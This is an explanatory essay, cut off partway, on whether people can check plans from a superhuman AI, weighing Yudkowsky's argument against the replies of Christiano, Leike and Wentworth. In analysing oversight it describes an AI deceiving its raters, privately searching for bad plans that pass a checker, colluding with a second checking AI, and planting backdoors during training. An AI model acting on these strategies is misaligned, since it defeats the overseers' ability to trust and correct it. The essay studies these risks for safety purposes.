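# Can humans understand a plan proposed by a superhuman AI, and is understanding it easier than inventing it?

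## What it means to check, understand or invent a plan

A superhuman AI outperforms the best people in at least one field. When it proposes a plan, which may be a course of action, a design, a proof or a program, people have to decide whether to act on something none of them could have produced. How well they can decide is an open question in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

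Much of the hope for safe AI assumes that humans can judge an AI's work well enough. Developers train AI systems partly by grading their output, and the grades are useful only if the graders can tell good output from bad. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. To check the model's answer independently, a grader would have to read a lot of those records. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a solution would have to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. The French AI safety centre CeSIA says that all such methods depend on checking an answer being easier than producing it. Plans to let AI systems do safety research themselves depend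 on this too, and the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats difficulty in evaluating the results as a possible barrier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using these oversight protocols in production.

### Four abilities that come apart

"Understanding the plan" can mean at least four abilities. Generation is finding or inventing a plan that meets a goal. Verification, or checking, is deciding whether a given plan meets a stated goal. Understanding is grasping why the plan works, well enough to explain it, adapt it and say when it would fail. Foresight is knowing all the plan's other effects, including any that nobody thought to mention in the goal.

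People can invent a drug and verify that it works without understanding how it works. Levetiracetam, a widely used epilepsy drug, is an example. Its discoverers found it by random screening, according to *Synaptic Vesicle Glycoprotein 2A*, a review of the protein to which the drug binds. Researchers could verify that it worked without knowing its mechanism, because a clinical trial only has to count seizures. American regulators approved it in 1999, and it is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children. Yet *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, published more than 25 years after that approval, still describes the precise mechanism as unclear. Researchers know where the drug binds but not how that stops a seizure.

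Levetiracetam is not an isolated case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a known mechanism if a drug proves safe and reasonably effective, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) sorted every new drug that the American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023 by how it works. They classified 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (about 8%) and 12 of the European agency's 424 (about 3%) as "unclear".

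People can also understand things they could not have invented. A car mechanic who could not have designed a modern engine can still make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the mechanic to illustrate the view, held by several philosophers, that understanding is an ability to handle new cases, beyond believing true statements about old ones.

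Foreseeing all of a plan's effects is even harder. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the body uses to make it, and pharmacologists understand that step well. They believe statins also have effects that nobody designed them to have, such as stabilising the fatty plaques in arteries. Those effects happen to be welcome, but understanding the main mechanism didn't guarantee that they would be.

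People are poor judges of whether they understand something, which matters a great deal when the explanation comes from the party that wants its plan accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil on illusions of understanding: many people think they know how pedalling drives a bicycle forward, but get it badly wrong when they try to explain it. The philosopher Henk de Regt separates the feeling of understanding from actual understanding and argues that either can occur without the other. A checker's feeling that an AI's explanation makes sense is therefore weak evidence that the checker understands the plan. A better test is to ask the checker what would happen if some part of the plan changed.

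Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can pass understanding on to another. Myles Burnyeat held that telling someone something does not pass on understanding in the way it passes on knowledge. Stephen Grimm's counterexample is a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic", after which everybody understands why. This works because the listeners already have the concepts they need. If a plan used concepts that no person has yet, the listener would have to learn those first, and it is unclear how long that would take.

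### Factoring 8,051

An arithmetic problem gives a precise example of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes, and no calculator, to factor 8,051 (write it as a product of smaller whole numbers).

The slow method is trial division, which means dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) until one goes in exactly. You can stop at the square root, which is a little under 90, because two factors larger than that would multiply to more than 8,051. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

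There is a shortcut for factoring 8,051, but the young Pomerance didn't find it in a couple of minutes of looking, and he then started dividing too late to solve the problem. The number equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always factors into a difference times a sum, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who sees this knows why the number factors as it does, and also that the method is quick only when the two factors are close to the number's square root. Someone who only multiplies 83 by 97 can be just as certain that the answer is right without knowing either of these things.

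Checking the factors with one multiplication instead of finding them with twenty-three divisions saves only a little work, but the gap grows with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, points out that if someone multiplies two primes of 1,000 digits each, recovering them is practically impossible, while confirming them takes a split second. Factoring is among the problems that complexity theorists call NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Pomerance concludes that people can get by without a proof that a factoring method works in general, because the integers have "the last and definitive word" on each result. This matters for AI because a person can check an answer without trusting whatever found it or knowing how it works.

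That is the good case. Two things about the same example are less encouraging.

The neighbouring number 8,053 is prime. Someone who is told that it has no smaller factors, and who knows only trial division, has to try all 24 primes below its square root, which is as much work as the original discoverer did. One example is enough to show that something exists, but showing that nothing of the kind exists raises the question of how hard one has to look. Mathematicians can sometimes get around this with a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes an answer quick to check. Primes have such certificates. The claim that a plan has no disastrous side effect is also a claim that nothing of some kind exists, but nobody knows how to write a certificate for it in general. Another AI might help by pointing out a suspected flaw, since judging whether a reported software bug is real is easier than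 finding it, as a speaker observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If that second AI reported no flaws, however, that would prove much less.

The other reason for discouragement is that a person can check an answer without foreseeing the consequences of using it. Some of the ciphers that protect internet traffic rely on large numbers that outsiders cannot factor. A person who receives the two factors of such a number can immediately confirm them by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show that publishing them would expose somebody's messages.

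### Formal proofs

Few plans can be checked with a single multiplication, but mathematics has a general way to check proofs. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof checker, can test every step against fixed rules of logic. The best-known such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that computer code is correct. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from what came before, without understanding the proof's strategy, so it can handle proofs far too long for anyone to read.

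Writing formal proofs in Lean used to take teams of volunteers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that AI can now generate them, and that some researchers use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that others can follow. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that mathematicians expect proofs to provide both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true. A formal proof can provide the certainty without the understanding.

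The certainty covers only the statement that was proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,051 splits into smaller numbers, and asks for a formal proof that there are whole numbers a and b whose product is 8,051. The checker would correctly accept a proof that offers 1 × 8,051, because the specification, the exact statement of what the proof is supposed to achieve, doesn't rule out 1. A reader can spot this omission quickly in a one-line statement about arithmetic. A specification for "cure this disease without doing anything we would regret" would have many more places where an omission could go unnoticed.

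### Honest and adversarial proposers

How hard a plan is to check depends on who made it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which are meant to be valid but may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs in the software. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious by default and recommends a stricter procedure for them. The person who wants the theorem writes its statement in a trusted environment, and the other party supplies only the proof. A tool confirms that the proved statement exactly matches the original, and then several independently written checkers check the steps. The manual also lists what could still go wrong, including a bug common to every checker and a human error in the original statement.

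Outside mathematics the difference is larger, because people seldom check everything. Consider a plan with 1,000 steps and a checker who has time to examine 100 of them, picked at random. If an honest but careless proposer has made ten mistakes, the checker finds at least one of them about two times in three. An adversarial proposer, one that is trying to get a bad plan accepted, needs only one fatal flaw, which the checker finds one time in ten. If the proposer can guess which steps the checker will skip, the chance falls to zero.

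An adversarial proposer can also mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence affects how people read it, so a checking procedure can reach the right verdict on one claim while steering the judge's later beliefs. A checker usually does not know whether a proposer is adversarial. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* argues that oversight matters most when people cannot tell whether any AI model is trustworthy.

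### Plans that people can try first

The difficulty also depends on whether people can try the plan out safely. A few hundred volunteers can take a new medicine before millions of patients do, and doctors can stop prescribing it if something goes wrong. Because researchers could test levetiracetam in a trial, nobody needed to know how it works.

Some plans can't be rehearsed in this way. There is only one atmosphere, so a plan to change its chemistry can't be tested at full scale beforehand, and small experiments miss any effects that appear only at full scale. People then have to reason from the plan to its consequences, so checking it depends on understanding and foresight. Trials are also less reliable when the proposer is adversarial, because it can design a plan that works well only until the trial ends.

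### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can accept a bad plan or reject a good one. It can easily avoid the first error by rejecting every plan, or the second by accepting every plan, but keeping both rare is hard. How rare each error has to be depends on how much harm it does.

If ten of 1,000 plans are bad, a checker who catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones will accept 891 good plans and one bad one. That is an excellent result if the bad plan wastes an afternoon, but if it does more harm than the 891 good plans do good, people would have been better off rejecting every plan.

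On the chat forum for the Lean proof checker, Rute (2025) discussed a tool that compares a proof with the theorem it was meant to prove. Rute thought it "fine" for the tool to wrongly reject a few proofs, but said it should never wrongly accept one, and that any false acceptance should shock people and be fixed quickly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies similar caution to a person weighing a single AI model's answer. The person decides whether to accept the answer based only on the checks it has passed, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through, so that the model's persuasiveness has as little influence as possible.

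Drug regulators cannot be so strict, because rejecting a good drug deprives sick people of it. Lau and Seifert cite an earlier comparison of 107 applications in which the American and European agencies agreed in 91 to 98% of cases. Most of the disagreements came from how each agency interpreted the evidence that a drug worked. When they disagreed, either one agency had made an error or the two had given different weight to the harms of approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one.

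The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any AI plan powerful enough to matter would rest on facts that people do not know, so they could not check it before carrying it out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others reply that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The evidence on this dispute comes from complexity theory, experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger advisers, the AI-made proofs of 2026, machine-made designs, and delegated work such as software that has no quick test.

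## Yudkowsky's argument that people could not check a powerful plan

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, to its donors. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), gave the reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One was that the institute had neglected what he thought was a much safer way to use a very capable AI, which was to have it work out and display a plan and let people decide whether to act on it.

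### An AI that only displays its plan

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky called a program like this a tool and distinguished it from an agent. Both would start by calculating which action maximises some quantity, given the data they have. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would summarise the calculation for the user, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. Since nobody has instructed the tool to maximise anything through its summary, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be misleading.

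Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools, but conceded that the institute had never answered the point clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote a reply. In the discussion that followed, he objected to reasoning from Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. He pointed instead to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions would be much harder to explain than Google Maps' routes.

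He also saw a problem with the summary. A powerful AI will meet whatever definition of a good summary it is given in the way that scores best. If a good summary is one that leads to a good outcome, the highest-scoring summary may be a false one that steers the user towards whatever the AI counts as good. If a good summary is one that leaves the user happy, the AI could score well by talking the user into taking drugs. It would be better to judge a summary by how accurately the user understands what the plan will do. Developers could measure that by asking users to predict the plan's effects and comparing their predictions with what happens. But they would have to carry out the plan first or trust the AI's own forecast as the right answer.

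Karnofsky was also skeptical of checking in general. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined that the institute had designed an all-powerful AI along with a formal argument that it would be benevolent, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had reviewed the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". So he and Yudkowsky disagreed about less than it seems, since neither would have trusted expert approval of an untested plan. But Karnofsky expected people to get most of what they needed from plans they could look over, adjust and test, and Yudkowsky didn't.

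### Four points from 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long numbered list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 28, 29, 30 and 36 bear on whether people could inspect an AI's plan before carrying it out. They rely on an idea from earlier in the list, the pivotal act, which is his term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Rearranged as a single argument, they run roughly as follows:

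1. People need an AI's help with a pivotal act, because they have no way of performing one now.
2. A plan for such an act will use something that the AI has worked out and people don't know. At the very least, it will use the fact that this series of actions leads to the result they want.
3. An AI that is smarter than people in some field considers options that they don't, and they can't follow all the consequences of its proposals in their heads.
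4. The plan takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether its consequences will be good.
5. People who lack the relevant facts can study a complete and accurate design and still not see what it will do.
6. So no plan is both strong enough to serve as a pivotal act and open to human checking before anyone carries it out.

Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plan beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't count on understanding the plan of a hostile human of their own intelligence that well. If the AI is strong enough to matter, its plan uses facts they don't know. This argument doesn't assume that the AI is dishonest, so Karnofsky's point that a tool has no motive to trick anyone doesn't refute it.

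The first half of the dilemma doesn't hold in every field, though. Any scrambled Rubik's Cube has a solution of 20 moves or fewer. People can't reliably find one unaided, but a child can follow it on a second cube and see everything it does. A cube is a closed world with a few kinds of move and no hidden parts. Yudkowsky (2015) had already allowed for such cases in *Cognitive uncontainability*, where he pointed out that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as long as it can't act outside the game, for example by paying a bystander to punch its opponent. So the dilemma has to be about plans that act on the open world.

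The claim about unknown facts also needs to be stronger. The young Pomerance didn't know the factors of 8,051, but he could have confirmed them in seconds if someone had shown them to him. Every solution to a puzzle contains a fact the solver didn't know beforehand, so unknown facts alone can't make a plan uncheckable. People may also be unable to do something because it is too much work, like searching a huge program for bugs that are easy to confirm once someone reports them. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if a pivotal plan depends on facts about how the world works that people don't know and can't safely test in advance.

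### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky's best-known example of such a plan is the design for an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot. It then releases the heat outdoors and lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to chill the air inside. In point 36, he argues that people in the thirteenth century could see the correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses regularities of nature that they didn't know about.

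The comparison predates the list. The 2015 article set it in the eleventh century, and a companion article, *strong uncontainability*, set it in the tenth. A householder of that time would understand the problem of a hot house and have sensible ideas for cooling it, such as moving somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. But even if he happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until someone told him how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

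This is called strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable, relative to some person, when the person can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. The chess computer Deep Blue was uncontainable on the board, since anyone who could predict its exact moves could have played at least as well. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it also has strategies that the person wouldn't recognise as good even after seeing them, because they work through causes that the person can't yet model.

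Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI. But people can sometimes check what they couldn't predict. Deep Blue's opponents couldn't predict its moves, but they could recognise checkmate. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for a single program, especially one written to be easy to check.

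Yudkowsky's air conditioner example depends heavily on two restrictions. The medieval reader sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". If a visitor could explain it, he could start by having a blacksmith ram a close-fitting piston down a cylinder to compress the air inside. This produces heat that the blacksmith can feel for himself, so he doesn't have to take the visitor's word for it. A few more lessons like this would make the blueprint much less mysterious, though the electric motor would take longer to explain.

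Nobody knows whether every superhuman plan breaks down into facts that people could learn and test one at a time. *Strong uncontainability* lists as an open question whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The medieval householder isn't much like the chimpanzee, because he has a modern brain and lacks only some physics. If people stand to a superhuman AI as he stands to us, they could be taught what they need to know, but the teaching might take anywhere from an afternoon to fifty years.

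The same article gives reasons for and against expecting such plans to exist. Tenth-century people didn't know the laws that air conditioners use, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the real ones. But chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know where they come from, so they can be confident that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Surprises are more likely in fields that people understand poorly. In point 36, Yudkowsky worried about the human mind. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that brains respond to some inputs in ways people would never have guessed, and he expects a superintelligence to find many more such inputs. People who check a plan have to read it, so its wording acts on their minds, which are poorly understood.

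### Ruling out disaster without foreseeing everything

Yudkowsky writes that people could not work out *all* the results of an AI's plan. Nobody can do that for a human plan either, and people build bridges and pass laws anyway. His own standard for success is low. In the 2022 list he says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a checker only has to rule out catastrophe, which doesn't require foreseeing everything.

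People can sometimes rule out a catastrophe without understanding the plan. A sealed device that holds one kilowatt-hour of energy can't flatten a city, whatever is inside it. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will carry its load without knowing why the designer chose its odd shape. Such limits come from well-established physics, and they hold however clever an adversary is.

They fail for anything that can draw on resources outside itself. A device that copies itself isn't limited by the energy it started with, nor is a message that persuades people to act. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to release self-copying microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Nobody has a certificate that a plan like that will do nothing terrible. He says he doesn't advocate this plan and uses it only to indicate how powerful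 a pivotal act would have to be.

So points 28 and 29 show, at most, that people can never rule out disaster from plans whose effects can spread. Whether people need such plans depends on the dispute about pivotal acts.

### Switching the machine on

Medieval householders who doubted the blueprint could have built the machine and tested it. They would have learned within minutes that it cools a room, centuries before anyone could explain how, much as trials showed that levetiracetam works without explaining how it does.

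They wouldn't have learned everything from the trial. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the gases didn't burn or poison people. Engineers understood how the gases cooled the air, and millions of machines worked as expected. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realized that the gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. People had understood the cooling mechanism and used the gases successfully for more than forty years without discovering their most important side effect. The damage was slow enough that governments had time to phase the gases out.

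Yudkowsky doesn't deny any of this. He thinks that people with unlimited retries would work out how to build safe AI within about a hundred years. But he argues that they won't get those retries, because the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In his view, smaller trials help less than they seem to, because tests of weaker AIs won't reveal problems that appear only at high levels of capability. A medical trial tests the drug that patients will later take, whereas a trial of a weak AI tests a different AI from the one developers are worried about.

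This is the strongest part of his case, and it is much narrower than the claim that people can't check powerful plans. It applies to plans that people can run only once, or that behave differently at full scale. Karnofsky's 2012 remark about feedback loops implies much the same thing.

### How a better proposer finds the checker's mistakes

Everything so far would apply to an honest AI, but Yudkowsky has a separate argument about an AI that optimises for approval. In a 2023 interview he said that if developers kept making an AI smarter until he started voting for its proposals, it would learn how to fool him. He had watched other people fall for arguments that didn't fool him, and concluded that he was probably like them without realising it. In the 2022 list he argues more technically that human raters make systematic errors, and that an AI that learns to predict their ratings accurately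 will learn the errors too.

A fairly good checker may not be good enough if the AI searches through many plans. Suppose a checker catches 999 bad plans in every 1,000. A single bad plan then has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the AI searches through 1,000 bad plans, and the checker's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for better checkers and longer searches.

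| Bad plans that slip past the checker | AI searches 1,000 bad plans | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Making a human checker ten times more reliable doesn't help if the AI also searches ten times as many plans, and it is easier to make computers faster than to make people more careful.

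This can happen even if the AI intends no harm. Suppose it generates 10,000 candidate plans for a hard task, of which ten are good, and submits one that it predicts people will approve. The checker, which rejects 99.9% of bad plans, would pass all ten good plans and about ten of the 9,990 bad ones, so a plan that passes is as likely to be bad as good. If the task is harder and only one candidate is good, about ten of the eleven plans that would pass are bad, so passing is weaker evidence that a plan is good.

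The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that a checker's mistakes are independent. Real checkers' mistakes cluster in the areas they understand poorly. If a checker misses one plan in 1,000 because there is one topic in 1,000 that she doesn't understand, she will catch all 1,000 bad plans on a topic she knows well, but an AI that knows which topic she doesn't understand needs only one attempt. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bad plans gets through could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

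The AI's chance of success also depends on whether it can search privately for a bad plan that will fool the checker. If it has to submit its bad plans openly, and the developers shut it down the first time they catch one, it gets a single attempt and succeeds 0.1% of the time. To do better, it needs a model of the checker good enough to predict her mistakes, so that it can test plans privately and show her only one it expects her to approve. An AI trained on huge numbers of human approvals and rejections would be well placed to learn such a model.

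Adding a second checker helps a lot if the two make unrelated mistakes. Two checkers who each miss one bad plan in 1,000 would together miss one in a million, which brings the 63% down to 0.1%. If they trained at the same university and share the same blind spots, the second adds very little. Yudkowsky expects a second AI to be no better as a checker, because it could collude with the first. In his example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and designs microscopic machines, while another wants paperclips and checks the designs. The designer offers the checker half the universe to let a bad design through. The deal requires each AI to trust the other's promise, which he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs could arrange by reasoning about each other's code. Two present-day models reviewing each other's work are far from that level.

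### One large plan or many small ones

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that people need a pivotal act, which means someone must use the first AI capable of destroying the world to prevent any more of them. In a 2021 discussion he guessed that, at best, only a few groups would have such AI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would use it carelessly. He holds that no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, because if there were one, people could already do it without an AI's help.

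The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in that discussion that the first powerful AIs could speed up safety research instead. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having them design microscopic machines, because they would have to think in great detail about how to build AI and about human psychology. Christiano rejects the premise that any single act has to be pivotal. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many contributions, including safety research and convincing demonstrations of what unsafe AI can do.

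If Christiano is right, most of the argument no longer applies. People could ask for plans small enough to test and abandon the ones that went badly. They would still face the chlorofluorocarbon problem, in which a long series of individually sensible steps has a joint effect that nobody looked for, but people have sometimes caught this old problem in time. If Yudkowsky is right about the deadline, small steps may be checkable but too slow. Which of them is right depends on how quickly dangerous AI spreads and whether governments can slow it down, not on whether people can check plans, so a person could accept the whole argument about air conditioners and still side with Christiano.

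### What can be definitely tested

Yudkowsky accepts that people can check some of what an AI produces. In 2021 he said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, and nobody had to explain the theorem to humans, he would immediately make that the priority. He didn't know of any such theorem. In the 2023 interview he agreed that it is much easier to tell whether an AI has lied about how a protein folds, which people can check with crystallography, than whether it has lied about a method for making a superintelligence safe. When the interviewer suggested asking for a mathematical proof that the method works, he answered that anyone able to state the right theorem would already have solved nearly all of the problem. If the AI supplied the theorem too, people would be relying on its informal account of what the theorem meant.

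Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the wider case about extinction in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later was a striking example of work that people can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky took this as bad news, because people can also definitely test whether one AI is better than another at making AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same production line might be able to enrich it further.

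On this view, easy checking can make matters worse. Developers can measure whether a new AI writes faster code or proves more theorems, so progress there can be very quick, but they have no comparable measure of whether it would behave well in situations no test has covered. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect this gap to persist. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions, but goals that match what developers want on every test and differ elsewhere produce no failed predictions to correct.

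## The reply that checking is easier than inventing, and the objections to it

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list later the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" about whether people could check an AI's proposals. In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He added that this claim wasn't central to his hopes for safe AI.

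### Christiano's examples

When a reader asked for examples from different fields, Christiano began with his own, theoretical computer science. He thinks that even a mediocre researcher there can recognise an important new idea that she could never have had herself. In machine learning, readers often can't judge work from the paper alone, and may need to inspect the code or wait for somebody else to repeat the experiment. People who commission software can judge it by using it and by having the programmer explain it and write good tests.

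His next example was general relativity, which is much easier to check against what astronomers already see than to come up with. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein needed eight years to find the theory that explains the discrepancy, and a physics student can now follow the calculation in an afternoon.

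Christiano also said that verifying how the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, supports some claim is easier than designing and building the collider. That is true, but physicists built the collider largely to check claims. Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, in papers a few pages long. Physicists did not confirm that it exists until 2012, using a machine that cost billions of dollars. If building the collider counts as part of checking, then checking was harder than inventing in this example.

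A buyer can test a computer chip without knowing how to make one. Christiano thought that chip designs and manufacturing processes are also almost certainly easier to evaluate than to invent, though he had less first-hand experience with them. He argued that someone who tries hard to make chips that people will *think* are useful will usually make useful ones, because convincing fakes are harder to make than useful chips.

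This is only true if buyers test what they buy. The British businessman James McCormick got rich selling Iraq thousands of hand-held "bomb detectors", each a swivelling aerial on a handle with no working electronics. Guards relied on them at checkpoints for years before a court convicted him of fraud in 2013. His customers could have exposed the fake in a day by hiding explosives in one of ten boxes and asking a guard to find them, a few dozen times over, but they didn't test the devices properly.

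Christiano's last group was fields without firm tests, such as philosophy, forecasting the distant future and devising ways to make AI safe. It seemed obvious to him that judging work in these fields is easier than producing it, particularly if the author has to justify it convincingly. He acknowledged that others had different intuitions, and he wasn't sure how to argue with them.

Unfortunately, this last group matters most. In his other examples, the checker can usually run or measure something, or compare a theory with known facts, but Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that people can't safely try first. Asking for a convincing justification doesn't help much if the AI proposing the plan has learned what convinces people.

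### Leike's evidence

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar claim in December 2022. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. He also observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging a reported bug is easier than finding it. A good bug report gives an input that makes the program misbehave and identifies the line of code responsible. A programmer can try that input and read that line, which is much less work than searching the whole program for a mistake that may not be there.

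Leike found the same pattern in sport, where a crowd can tell who is winning a match that few of them could play in, and nobody would watch if they couldn't. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Managers judge their employees' work in far less time than it takes to do, and he argued that if these evaluations didn't work at all, companies that skipped them would save money and outcompete the others.

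Leike's best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which once had two committees judge the same papers independently. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he called an incredibly high rate.

The committees' 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because they would have agreed on 62.5% of the papers by choosing at random. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives, so two random committees would both accept about 6% and both reject about 56%. At that acceptance rate, disagreeing about 23% of the papers means that each committee rejects 46% of those the other accepts. Leike reports much better agreement, 94%, on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. So 12 hours seem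 to be enough to recognise an outstanding paper but not to sort the rest reliably. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both might have missed the same mistake.

Leike himself listed several exceptions. Many dietary supplements on sale don't contain what is on the label, because customers would need a laboratory to find out. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also described how a malicious AI could give a new AI model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. The AI could do this by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. He thought that if a program might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

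### A biased sample

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that Christiano and Leike are generalising from the wrong cases. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that computer scientists get much of their intuition from NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample comes from computability theory and concerns whether a program will ever stop running. He thinks everyday experience is also biased towards cases that are easy to check. People mostly pay others to do things when they can tell whether they got what they paid for, so the work they delegate will look easy to check even if most work isn't.

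Christiano replied that these are the right cases to look at, because the question is whether people can delegate work to AI, and they can choose what to ask for. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Checking it would take extremely precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but you could ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, a client who can't follow a program can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

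That is a good answer when an honest proposer hands over borderline work. Wentworth was more worried about an adversarial proposer, which would look for a pile that seems a foot tall to everybody but isn't. Sending work back also assumes that people can check some version of it. There is always a taller pile of sand, but nobody knows whether every plan worth having has an obviously safe version. Yudkowsky thinks the plans that matter have no such version.

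### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's next objection is that buyers don't notice flaws they don't know to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he lists household items such as his keyboard, chair, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal a flaw that he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, but the pain starts only hours later, and it takes some thought to work out the cause. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't affect sales.

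Wentworth and Christiano had already argued at length about one such product, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. The machine gets rid of heat by blowing hot air out of a window. With one hose, that air comes from the room, so warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps to replace it. A second hose lets the machine draw the air from outdoors instead. Wentworth thought one-hose machines so inefficient that no informed customer would choose one.

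In the discussion under *Preregistration* (2022), where Wentworth announced that he would test this, Christiano explained how he had estimated the loss:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust − indoor temperature)

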